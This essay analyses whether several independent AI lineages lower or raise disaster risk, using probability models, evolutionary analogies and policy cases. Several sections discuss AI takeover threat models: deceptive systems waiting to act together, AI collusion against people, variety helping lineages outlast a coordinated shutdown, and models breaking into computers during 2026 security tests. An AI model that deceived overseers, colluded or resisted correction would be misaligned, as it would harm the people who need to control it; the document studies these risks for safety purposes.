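Four lineages are much safer than one if sound systems can contain or replace flawed ones, but more than three times as dangerous if a single flawed system can cause a disaster. The risk also depends on how reliable the lineages are. If 60% of lineages were flawed and any two flawed ones could cause a disaster, the chance of disaster with four lineages would be 82%. Someone who thinks safe AI is very hard to build therefore has less reason to want several attempts running at once.

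Adding lineages reduces the chance of disaster only if the number of flawed lineages needed to cause one also grows. If two flawed lineages are always enough, the chance of disaster is 8% with five lineages, 11% with six and 26% with ten. If half the lineages must be flawed, the chance with ten is 0.16%.

Sound systems may also fail to contain a flawed one. Suppose three sound lineages can stop a single flawed one 80% of the time but can never stop two. The chance of disaster with four lineages is then 11%, slightly higher than with one. Four would be safer only if the sound lineages stopped a single flawed one more than about 84% of the time.

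All these figures assume independence. To add correlation, suppose that with probability ρ the lineages are either all flawed or all sound, and that otherwise they are independent.

| Flawed lineages a disaster takes | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 34% | 30% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| At least two | 5.2% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 9.0% | 10% |
| At least three | 0.37% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 8.1% | 10% |
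| All four | 0.01% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 10% |

Correlation of this kind moves every row towards the 10% of a single lineage but never past it, so it reduces the good or harm diversity does without turning one into the other. Chen found a ρ of about 0.4 between different developers' models on hard test questions. At that value, the chance that all four lineages are flawed is 4%, four hundred times the figure for independent lineages but less than half the figure for one lineage. But mistakes on tests may be a poor guide to how often dangerous flaws coincide.

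### How many failures different dangers take

Diversity among AI systems helps when one company has an outage. If hospitals and banks can switch to another company's systems, the outage is a nuisance, and it becomes a disaster only when most of the alternatives are down too.

Whether diversity protects against deliberate attacks depends on how many systems the attacker must defeat. Someone who wants to disable a whole country's payment systems has to defeat most of them, and varied designs make that harder. But varied designs help a thief who needs to fool only one agent, as in the trust attacks described earlier.

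A single agent can cause some of the worst harms. If one agent helps a terrorist make a pathogen, it doesn't help that a thousand others would have refused. Each extra lineage adds to this danger, so the relevant row is the one that starts at 34%. But precautions can change how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. If an agent deletes a company's records, the damage is permanent unless there are backups, in which case the company loses a day's work. When harm is slow, visible or reversible, people and sound AI systems have time to respond, so it takes more failures to cause a disaster.

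A group of AI systems that tried to take power from people would probably need more resources than whoever resisted them, so the size of each lineage matters as well as the number. Suppose they need more than half of the computing power that AI runs on, and each lineage independently has a 10% chance of being flawed. If four lineages have a quarter of the computing power each, at least three must be flawed, and the chance of that is 0.37%. If one lineage has 40% and the other three have 20% each, the chance that flawed lineages hold more than half is 2.8%. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single lineage, because only the largest lineage matters.

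Counting flawed lineages leaves out disasters caused by interactions between sound ones. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents which faithfully serve different people may still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. Agents may also have dangerous capabilities as a group that none has alone. For example, one agent might search chemistry papers for anyone who asks, and another might order laboratory supplies for anyone who pays. Diversity may make such combinations more likely, because agents with different abilities can supply what the others lack.

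### Hubinger's case for expecting alike systems

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably be very alike during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is homogeneous if the systems in use are similar and heterogeneous if they vary. Hubinger cares most about similarity in alignment, meaning whether systems pursue the goals people meant to give them.

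The reasons are mostly economic. Training an advanced system will cost far more than running it, so its developer will be able to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own. A government that refuses to depend on another country's system may train one anyway, but it will copy the method that has already worked because a failed attempt would be so expensive. Developers will also use their first advanced systems to help build later ones, which will tend to be similarly aligned. Smaller, more reckless groups will eventually build an equivalent of the first system, but by then the leading systems will be far ahead.

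If Hubinger is right, ρ is close to 1 for the most important flaw, and the number of lineages hardly changes the risk. The outcome then depends almost entirely on whether the first advanced system is aligned. People couldn't count on aligned systems to restrain misaligned ones, because the two would be unlikely to exist at the same time. Disasters that start with a conflict between AI systems would be less likely, because similar systems should cooperate easily.

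Easy cooperation also makes a warning less likely. A deceptive system, which behaves well only until it can safely stop, might act too early if a rival was about to act first or if its developer was about to replace it with a system that had other goals. People would then discover the danger while they could still respond. If all the deceptive systems have the same goals, they have no reason to hurry and can wait until they are almost certain to succeed together.

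Critics replied that similar training methods may still produce different models. One expected developers to use much the same algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, and thought alignment would depend heavily on the fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system directs it to a particular task without changing whether it is aligned. The chess experiment by Dubiński and colleagues favours the critic on this point, since fine-tuning a model on number sequences alone made it much more likely to cheat.

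Another critic thought that training that goes wrong probably leaves each system with a random goal. Misaligned systems would then have different goals and less reason to wait for one another. Hubinger instead expects the same training process to go wrong in much the same way each time, because it favours goals that are simpler than the intended one. Some research on neural networks lends this some support, finding that the predictions of separately trained networks vary less once the networks grow beyond a certain size. But those experiments used ordinary test data, and two systems could make the same predictions on that data while pursuing different goals.

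Some also doubted that similar AI systems would cooperate. Humans are very alike and still fight, and even two exact copies can conflict if each wants resources for itself or for its own user. A rival developer might also skip the alignment work if it didn't improve everyday performance, which would leave aligned and misaligned systems side by side. Hubinger, however, thought copying the earlier developer's alignment method would be the easiest and least risky choice.

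The longest argument was about warnings. The critic who had raised fine-tuning listed several ways one could arise. A system might be too incompetent to hide its behaviour, try to deceive people and fail, or gamble because it was about to be replaced. A person or another AI system might also expose it. The critic thought uniformity makes only exposure by another AI system less likely. Hubinger thought it also makes failed deception and gambles rarer, because systems that act together are harder to defeat and a replacement would probably share the old system's goals. They meant partly different things by a warning. The critic counted deception discovered in a laboratory, while Hubinger required obvious harm from a system already in use.

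The break-ins during security tests in 2026 were warnings in the broader sense, since models behaved badly and their developers found out and published what had happened. They are weak evidence about the case that worried Hubinger, because a system patiently hiding its goals would have had good reason not to break into anyone's computers during a test.

### AI systems that restrain one another

If aligned and misaligned systems coexist, people could use some to restrain the others. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. The idea draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how weaker members of human groups band together to stop the strongest from dominating them, helped by weapons that let a weak person defeat a strong one. Similarly, AI systems with different goals, assisted by people, would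 give up some power to a collective that could stop any one of them from seizing control. Hendrycks wants the technical means for this cooperation in place early. The internet's designers did not plan for security, and decades of repairs have not fully made up for it.

The collective is useless if one system is stronger than all the others combined, as the lineage with 70% of the computing power would be. Hendrycks takes this possibility seriously because wealth and power are often very unequal, and because a robust AI system may have no flaw that a weaker rival could exploit.

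Hendrycks also warns that AI systems' ability to cooperate would be catastrophic if they colluded against people. The proposal replaces the risk from a single agent with a risk from the whole system, though a group with differing goals may be less dangerous. Using the earlier figures, suppose four equal lineages prevent a takeover unless at least three are flawed, but their means of cooperation also create some chance that all four collude. If their flaws are independent, this arrangement is safer than a single lineage when the chance of collusion is below about 9.7%. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is about 5.1%. Hubinger's argument suggests that collusion is most likely among similar systems, so the collective may need diversity to be trustworthy as well as to work.

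Hendrycks proposes guarding against collusion by keeping the collective of AI systems dependent on people. Algae depend on reef-building corals in a similar way, passing on up to 90% of the organic material they produce in return for shelter and nutrients. But people have little to offer advanced AI systems. Developers would have to create the dependence artificially, and Hendrycks expects that AI systems under evolutionary pressure would eventually get around it.

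### Hedging, and whose survival it protects

Selection can favour varied behaviour even when nobody plans it. The clearest demonstration is the two-action model that Brennan and Lo published in 2011 and that Lo and Zhao use to calculate adaptation times. Suppose the first action succeeds in 60% of generations and the second succeeds in the rest. Individuals who choose the successful action leave three offspring, and the others leave none. If all members of a lineage choose the first action, the lineage triples in a good generation and dies out in the first bad one, so it has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten generations. If 60% choose the first action and 40% the second, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.8 or 1.2 each generation and never dies out.

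The uniform lineage looks better on average. Its expected size after ten generations is 357 times its original size, compared with 85 times for the mixed lineage, but that average comes entirely from the rare cases in which it survives. Long-run growth depends instead on the expected logarithm of each generation's growth:

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Here m is the number of offspring a successful individual leaves. As before, p is the chance that the first action succeeds, and f is the share of members who choose it. The best mix is f = p, but only because the wrong choice is fatal. If members who chose wrongly left a fifth as many offspring as those who chose rightly, the best mix in the example would put 65% of members on the first action.

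Hedging works only if members of a lineage act differently in the same generation. Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that the benefit disappears when all copies take the same action, even if they choose that action at random. Identical AI systems that respond identically to the same event therefore lose this benefit.

The result is about whether a lineage survives, and people may not want it to. Lo and Zhao include a coordinated shutdown among the shocks that can hit all of a lineage's copies at once. Variety that helps AI systems outlast a hardware shortage may also help them outlast an attempt to correct them. Suppose a correction works on any given lineage 90% of the time. It then stops all of four independent lineages only 66% of the time. The other 34% is the same figure as in the first table, because the correction fails if even one lineage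 resists.

In the same paper, shared failures can even benefit people. After a shock, AI systems need help to recover, and people can choose to restore the ones that have been useful to them. Behaving well slows a system's growth in normal times but improves its chance of being restored after a shock. If people always restore the right systems, and the systems can't restore themselves, selection favours good behaviour in a share of cases equal to the chance of a shock in each training cycle divided by the fraction of a system's resources that good behaviour uses. With a 2% chance of a shock and 10% of resources used, that share is 20%. Making shocks half as frequent would halve it. It falls to zero once the systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

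Two of the paper's simulations start from identical conditions and differ only in their shocks. In one, five shocks in the first human generation slowed the AI population's growth, which gave people time to increase their capacity to restore AI systems. Good behaviour spread, and the human population kept growing. In the other, with only one shock, the AI population grew too fast, good behaviour disappeared and the human population declined towards zero. People came out ahead in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of shocks. Lo and Zhao chose these numbers for illustration, not as forecasts.

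Variety also affects what happens if people stop controlling which AI systems multiply. In the model, if nothing then rewards good behaviour, the least aligned type that exists eventually takes over. Suppose good behaviour reduces a type's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, and there are fifty AI generations in each human one. If people restore systems indiscriminately, the ratio of fully aligned systems to purely self-serving ones falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation. A disaster that at first required many flawed lineages may later require only one, because selection has multiplied that lineage.

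### Drift and joint failure in one model

A limit on variation can therefore be harmful over a few years and useful over decades. The following model compares one lineage with four over T years. It makes four assumptions:

- Each lineage starts with the same yearly chance, a, of a dangerous failure.
- Failures have correlation ρ, and with probability ρ all four lineages share one fate, as in the earlier table.
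- Selection among the four lineages raises the yearly chance of disaster by b every year. With only one lineage, there is no such selection.
- Changes that developers make in their updates affect both arrangements equally, so they cancel out.

When yearly chances are small, the expected number of disasters over T years is approximately:

One lineage: aT

Four lineages: gaT + bT²/2

The multiplier g compares the initial risk from four lineages with the risk from one. If a disaster requires all four to fail in the same year, g is about ρ. If one failure is enough, g is about ρ + 4(1 − ρ). Four lineages are safer only if g is below 1 and

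T < 2(1 − g)a / b

Suppose a is 1%, ρ is 0.4 and b is 0.1 percentage points. If a disaster requires all four lineages to fail, four are safer than one for the first twelve years, or for the first 120 years if b is a tenth as large. If one failure is enough to cause a disaster, four are never safer. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
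|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lineage | 5% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| Four, all must fail, b = 0.1 points | 3% | 9% | 24% | 43% |
| Four, all must fail, b = 0.01 points | 2% | 4% | 10% | 15% |
| Four, one is enough, b = 0.1 points | 14% | 28% | 53% | 72% |

Whether diversity can help at all thus depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster, and how long it helps depends on b. The real value of b is unknown. In the earlier example of three lineages, selection raised the rate of corner-cutting by about 0.6 percentage points a round, or about 2.4 points a year with four rounds a year. If each extra point added about 0.04 points to the yearly chance of disaster, b would be about 0.1.

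Some of the model's assumptions overstate the disadvantage of diversity. Selection slows as it uses up the variation it depends on, but the model assumes that the danger grows at the same rate indefinitely. If the added danger in the twelve-year example levelled off below 0.6 points a year, four lineages would be safer over any period. The single lineage may also drift if its approvers choose each successor by how well it sells. In that case, b is only the difference between the two rates of drift and could be close to zero.

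The model also favours diversity by assuming that all four lineages stay in use. If one spreads fastest and displaces the other three, g rises to 1 and the protection against joint failure disappears. People are then left with only that lineage, along with any dangerous traits that helped it spread.

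## Keeping different systems while holding selection down

A rule that gave each of the four lineages a fixed share of the agents would keep all four in use and stop selection among them. If no lineage can leave more copies than another, the covariance between fitness and trait in the Price equation is zero, however much the lineages differ.

In principle, limiting selection among AI systems does not have to make them more likely to fail together. Selection requires heritable differences that affect how often systems are copied, while protection from shared failure requires differences in when they fail. Many kinds of variation provide only one of these.

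| Variation among agents | Do descendants inherit it? | Does it affect copying? | Does it separate their failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models, open market | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Separately trained models, fixed shares | Yes | No | Partly |
| Skipping checks to save time | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Manner towards customers | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Memory layout, randomised on each machine | No | No | Only for attacks that depend on the layout |
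| Older and newer versions in use together | Yes | Not if a timetable decides who updates | Only for faults that came with the update |

### Fixed shares for approved lineages

Conservation breeders already use something like fixed shares. Animals bred in captivity adapt to it, which is a problem if their descendants are to live in the wild. One remedy is to have every family contribute the same number of offspring to the next generation. *Drosophila* fruit flies adapt quickly: in an experiment described in *Modeling problems in conservation genetics using captive Drosophila populations*, flies that had spent a year in captivity, about eight generations, scored twice as high on a measure of reproductive fitness as flies newly caught in the same place.

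*Does equalization of family sizes reduce genetic adaptation to captivity?* (Frankham, Manning and colleagues, 2000) tested this remedy on flies whose food contained copper sulphate. After 25 generations, flies with equal family sizes produced 8.8% more offspring per pair on this food than the original population did, while flies whose family sizes were not equalized produced 17.5% more. Equalizing family sizes only halved the adaptation because selection continued within each family. An AI developer with a guaranteed quarter of the market would likewise keep choosing among its own candidate versions, and might choose one that skips checks.

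The benefit also disappeared when Frankham and colleagues tested the flies in crowded conditions without copper sulphate, to imitate the wild. Both groups did worse than the original population, by 38% and 43%, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. In *Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs*, Frankham (2008) concluded that equal family sizes slow adaptation without reducing the harm that adaptation does to released populations, and recommended dividing captive populations and crossing them later. A regulator could similarly find less drift on approval tests but no improvement in the agents' everyday work.

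Equal shares reliably limit random drift. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* explains that equalising family sizes raises a population's effective size. Similarly, four lineages with a quarter of the agents each keep an effective number of four. But keeping the shares equal is difficult. According to *Integrating evolution in the management of captive zoo populations*, zoos often cannot breed all founders equally, and their records often show one founder dominating.

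Governments have also set each supplier's share when buying separately built machines. The U.S. Space Force planned to buy about 54 launches for its most demanding payloads from 2025 to 2029, with 28 from SpaceX, 19 from United Launch Alliance (ULA) and about seven from Blue Origin. In the first year, Space Systems Command (2025) assigned seven missions to SpaceX for $845.8 million and two to ULA for $427.6 million, or about $121 million and $214 million each. The missions differ, so not all of that gap is the added cost of using a second supplier.

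The arrangement came under strain in 2026. Novelly reports in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (2026) that in February ULA had to stop using its Vulcan rocket for national security missions because of a booster problem, and that in May Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded on the launchpad. In October the Space Force moved six launches to SpaceX, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). Vulcan then failed on a commercial flight in November. SpaceX plans to use its dependable Falcon 9 less and rely on its newer Starship.

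The Space Force could move launches because it had a second supplier, but each move increased its dependence on one company. Dividing work among several systems also requires spare capacity in each. If one of four equal AI lineages fails, the other three must each handle a third more work, and someone has to pay for computers that normally stand idle.

Another drawback is that equal shares limit use of the best performer. If one lineage gets 2% of invoices wrong and three others get 5% wrong, dividing the work equally produces an average error rate of 4.25%, compared with 2% if every organisation used the best lineage. Organisations assigned to the weaker lineages then have a reason to cheat, and they could do so covertly by training their approved model on the best model's answers. This would leave the official shares unchanged while making the lineages more alike.

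Fixed shares may also move selection to larger units. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes changes in the history of life that stopped individuals from reproducing separately. These changes suppressed fitness differences among the individuals but made selection among larger units possible. If several countries each fixed their own shares, businesses might move to the country with the fastest approved agents, and other countries might then copy its list of approved agents.

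### Random differences that nobody inherits

Programming languages leave many details open, such as where a program keeps its data in memory. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, usually settle these details the same way every time. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) proposed choosing them at random instead, so that an attack written for one computer would seldom work on another.

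Forrest and colleagues tried this against a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program more input than it has room for. The excess overwrites a stored address that tells the computer what to run next, so the attacker has to know how far away that address is. They modified a compiler to add between 8 and 64 random bytes to every sizeable block of temporary memory. The change defeated a known attack on a Linux printing program. It did not noticeably change the speed of two test programs, and they estimated that it would need 10–15% more temporary memory. Mainstream operating systems, including Windows Vista, later adopted randomised memory layouts.

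Selection cannot act on differences in layout between machines if each machine generates a new layout for itself. But if an organisation copies another's complete installation, it copies the layout too, and the difference becomes heritable.

The method cannot correct a flaw in what a program is designed to do. Forrest and colleagues required a program to give the same output for the same input on every computer, so a program that approves fraudulent invoices will approve them under every layout. They also did not expect the method to prevent race conditions, in which two programs interfere with each other through a shared file. *N-Variant Systems* adds that techniques of this kind depend on keeping the random choices secret from attackers.

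Varying the wording of an AI agent's instructions or the order in which it reads documents might stop an attack that relies on one exact sequence of words, but not a learned habit of skipping checks.

### Staged updates and archived models

A developer can also keep systems different for a limited time by updating them in stages. Suppose the thousand organisations each give their agent a hundred jobs a day, and ten of them receive a new version a month before the rest. If the new version has a flaw that appears once in a thousand jobs, the ten will probably notice it within days, and the other 990 never receive it. If the flaw appears once in 100,000 jobs, it has only a 26% chance of appearing during the month. Including a hundred organisations in the first stage raises that chance to 95%, but exposes ten times as many to the flaw.

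A staged rollout would very likely have caught the flaw in CrowdStrike's update, which crashed computers immediately. It offers little protection against a flaw triggered by a later event, such as the introduction of a new tax form, because every stage may finish before the event happens.

Less frequent updates also mean fewer rounds of selection. *Modeling problems in conservation genetics using captive Drosophila populations* lists a longer interval between generations among the ways to slow adaptation to captivity. In the earlier example of three lineages, replacing agents once a year instead of once a quarter would cut the yearly rise in corner-cutting from about 2.4 percentage points to 0.6. But less frequent updates also delay corrections. Developers will want a faster route for urgent repairs, and a fault can spread by that route, as it did at CrowdStrike.

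If a developer uses the results of each stage to promote whichever version the first organisations like best, the stages become another way of selecting for speed. A fixed timetable with a safety test at each step avoids this, provided the test can detect the trait.

Archived models provide variation that selection doesn't act on, since nobody copies them while they are in storage. They allow recovery from a recently introduced flaw, but only if someone keeps them usable. An old model needs compatible tools, enough computing power and staff who know how it behaves. Attackers may also have discovered its weaknesses since it was retired.

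### Ensembles and the rule that combines them

An organisation can also consult several models and take the majority answer. Hedden and Raghavan think a single shared algorithm could match a diverse set by being such an ensemble. Evidence on language models is mixed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of different models made errors independent enough for voting to work, but voting did worse than the best single model on Colombian law. *RAL2M* (2026) describes how voting can fail when several weaker models with similar errors outvote a stronger one.

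If every organisation uses the same ensemble, they all depend on the same rule for combining the models' outputs. If that rule mishandles a date format, or an attacker gains control of it, the problem affects them all, however different the models are.

Organisations can avoid part of this problem by using different committees. Four lineages can form four different committees of three, and a quarter of the organisations could use each one. If two lineages are wrong about an input, two of the four committees get it wrong. All four committees get it wrong only if at least three lineages are wrong.

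| Arrangement | Average error rate | Everyone wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same single model | 10% | 10% |
| Each organisation uses one of four models | 10% | 0.01% |
| Everyone uses the same committee of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Organisations use the four different committees | 2.8% | 0.37% |

Different committees reduce both kinds of error, but each organisation has to run three models instead of one. Correlation between lineages also removes much of the benefit. If the four lineages share one fate 40% of the time, as in the earlier model of correlated flaws, the last row becomes 5.7% and 4.2%.

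### Independent errors from one set of data

All these arrangements work better if the models' errors are independent, and the simplest way to achieve that is to train each model on separate data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how much independence developers can get from a single dataset.

They study systems that make yes-or-no decisions. Suppose k banks each use a model to approve or reject loans. An applicant who deserves a loan is turned away everywhere only if all k models are wrong. Let q be the chance that one training run produces a model that is wrong about this applicant, counting randomness in both the records in the dataset and the training process. If each bank has its own dataset, all k models are wrong with probability qᵏ. With four banks and q = 0.1, that is one in 10,000, compared with one in ten if the banks share one model.

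The main theorem concerns banks that share a dataset but each repeat the training with new random choices. It requires a training method that is stable in a particular sense. If the random choices stay the same and a different dataset of the same kind replaces the original, the decision about any given applicant must change with probability at most r. If q is also below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √r of possible datasets,

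P(all k are wrong) ≤ (2q + √r)ᵏ

Stability means that each set of random choices has a usual decision about the applicant, which rarely changes with the data. Since a training run is wrong only with probability q, at most a fraction 2q of the sets can have a wrong usual decision. On a typical dataset, at most a further fraction √r of the sets depart from their usual decision. Each repetition draws a new set, so the chance that every repetition is wrong is the product of their individual chances of being wrong.

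With q at 0.1 and r at 0.0001, the chance that all four banks fail together is at most about one in 500 for at least 99% of datasets. Even if all four were always wrong on the remaining 1%, they would fail together at most 1.2% of the time, compared with 10% for a shared model. With r at 0.01, the bound may not hold for up to 10% of datasets, so the guarantee is no better than sharing a model.

In the worst case, the data needed for stability grows roughly with 1/r². Reducing r from 0.01 to 0.0001 could take thousands of times as much data, whereas four separate datasets take only four times as much. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate datasets unless developers need stability for another reason. They also point out that two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can fail together less often than one model trained on all of it fails, though each of the two may be less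 accurate.

Retraining cannot supply information that is missing from the data. Suppose one deserving applicant in a thousand belongs to a group with unusual finances. A dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every bank that trains on it may then reject the group's members. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%.

A shared base model causes a similar problem. Suppose half of all possible base models lead to a 20% chance of error about an applicant after fine-tuning, and the other half lead to none. Four banks with separate bases would all be wrong about the applicant one time in 10,000, compared with eight times in 10,000 if they shared a base. Fine-tuning the same base again doesn't generally remove a blind spot inherited from it. The theorem covers simple classifiers rather than agents, but it is a reason to approve lineages with separate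 bases and data over many versions of one model.

### Who chooses the lineages, and who pays

Keeping several models costs more than keeping one, even when one would be enough. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) shows the problem on a small scale by dividing a fixed budget of data and computation among several models, so each additional model leaves less for the others. It describes the same study as infeasible at the scale of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Nobody has therefore directly measured the value of a fourth frontier lineage.

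A government could pay for reserve lineages as it pays for rockets, or charge the users of the most popular model. Private buyers are unlikely to support reserve lineages on their own, because each would bear the full disadvantage of using a weaker model but share the protection with everyone.

Whoever approves the lineages also has to decide whether they are different enough. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* recommends checking that any measure of difference predicts actual failures. But regulators could still disagree in good faith, since the result depends on the baseline, as Jo and colleagues showed. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) raises the further problem that a measure of diversity may partly reflect lack of skill, because more accurate models make more similar mistakes. A regulator who relied on such a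 measure could approve weaker models.

Approval can also make the lineages alike again. Suppose four lineages start with the same ten flaws, and each set of tests finds a random half of them. If all four developers correct their models against one set of tests, every lineage keeps the same five flaws. If each developer uses a different set, each lineage still keeps five flaws on average, but all four share only about 0.6 of a flaw. It would be better still for developers to share their results, so that each could correct every flaw that any set had found. A regulator who wants both reliability and independence should therefore give developers different tests and publish the flaws those tests find.

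### Records of descent

Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep records of their prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.) They also propose assessing five things before release: whether an agent can start new copies, whether its changes persist, how it can vary, what favors some variants over others, and what it can reach in the outside world. Variation is only one of the five, so a regulator could interrupt evolution by restricting one of the others and leave useful differences among systems in place.

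These records are meant to detect when agents begin to form evolving lineages, but they could also reveal common ancestry. Animal breeders use pedigrees this way. *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* explains that breeders calculate each animal's mean kinship, its average relatedness to the rest of the population, which is high for over-represented lines and low for rare ones. *Inbreeding and selection shape genomic diversity in captive populations* reports that breeding to keep mean kinship low reduced inbreeding and also helped limit adaptation to captivity.

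Suppose four suppliers each provide a quarter of all agents and, according to the records, two of them fine-tuned the same base model. Grouping agents by base model gives shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, so the four suppliers amount to about 2.7 lineages.

For this purpose, Rana and Singh's list would also need to include training data and the teacher models used in distillation. Otherwise, two models could share a teacher without the records showing it. Ancestry is also only a rough guide to which models will fail together, since separately trained models often make the same mistakes. Attackers could use public records to find agents that are likely to share a weakness, which is a reason to give full access only to inspectors.

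### Fixed shares compared with one lineage and an open market

Suppose four lineages skip checks on 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of jobs and start with equal shares of a thousand agents. In an open market, skipping checks saves time, and agents in the four lineages leave 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 copies each per quarter, in that order. Under fixed shares, each lineage always supplies 250 agents. The alternative is a single approved lineage that skips checks on 25% of jobs, the average of the four.

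Each lineage has a 1% chance a year of a failure that stops all its agents. There is a 0.4 probability that the four lineages fail or survive together, and otherwise their failures are independent. To keep the comparison simple, we assume that skipping checks doesn't affect these failures. The table shows the results after five years.

| | One lineage | Four, fixed shares | Four, open market |
|---|---|---|---|
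| Average rate of skipping checks | 25% | 25% | 38% |
| Share of the largest lineage | 100% | 25% | 80% |
| Yearly chance that over half of agents fail together | 1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Yearly chance that at least one lineage fails | 1% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Fixed shares match the single lineage on selective drift and do better on large joint failures. The open market starts with the same protection against these failures but loses it after two years, when the lineage that skips the most checks comes to make up more than half of all agents. But if one failed lineage is enough to cause a disaster, the single lineage is still the safest.

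The 25% average under fixed shares depends on developers not favouring check-skipping when they choose their own next versions. If fixed shares prevented only half of the market's drift, as they did with the flies, the average would reach about 31%. If a fifth of organisations ignored their assigned lineage and behaved as they would in an open market, the average would rise only to about 27.5%, and the yearly chance of losing more than half of the agents would stay low, at 0.42%.
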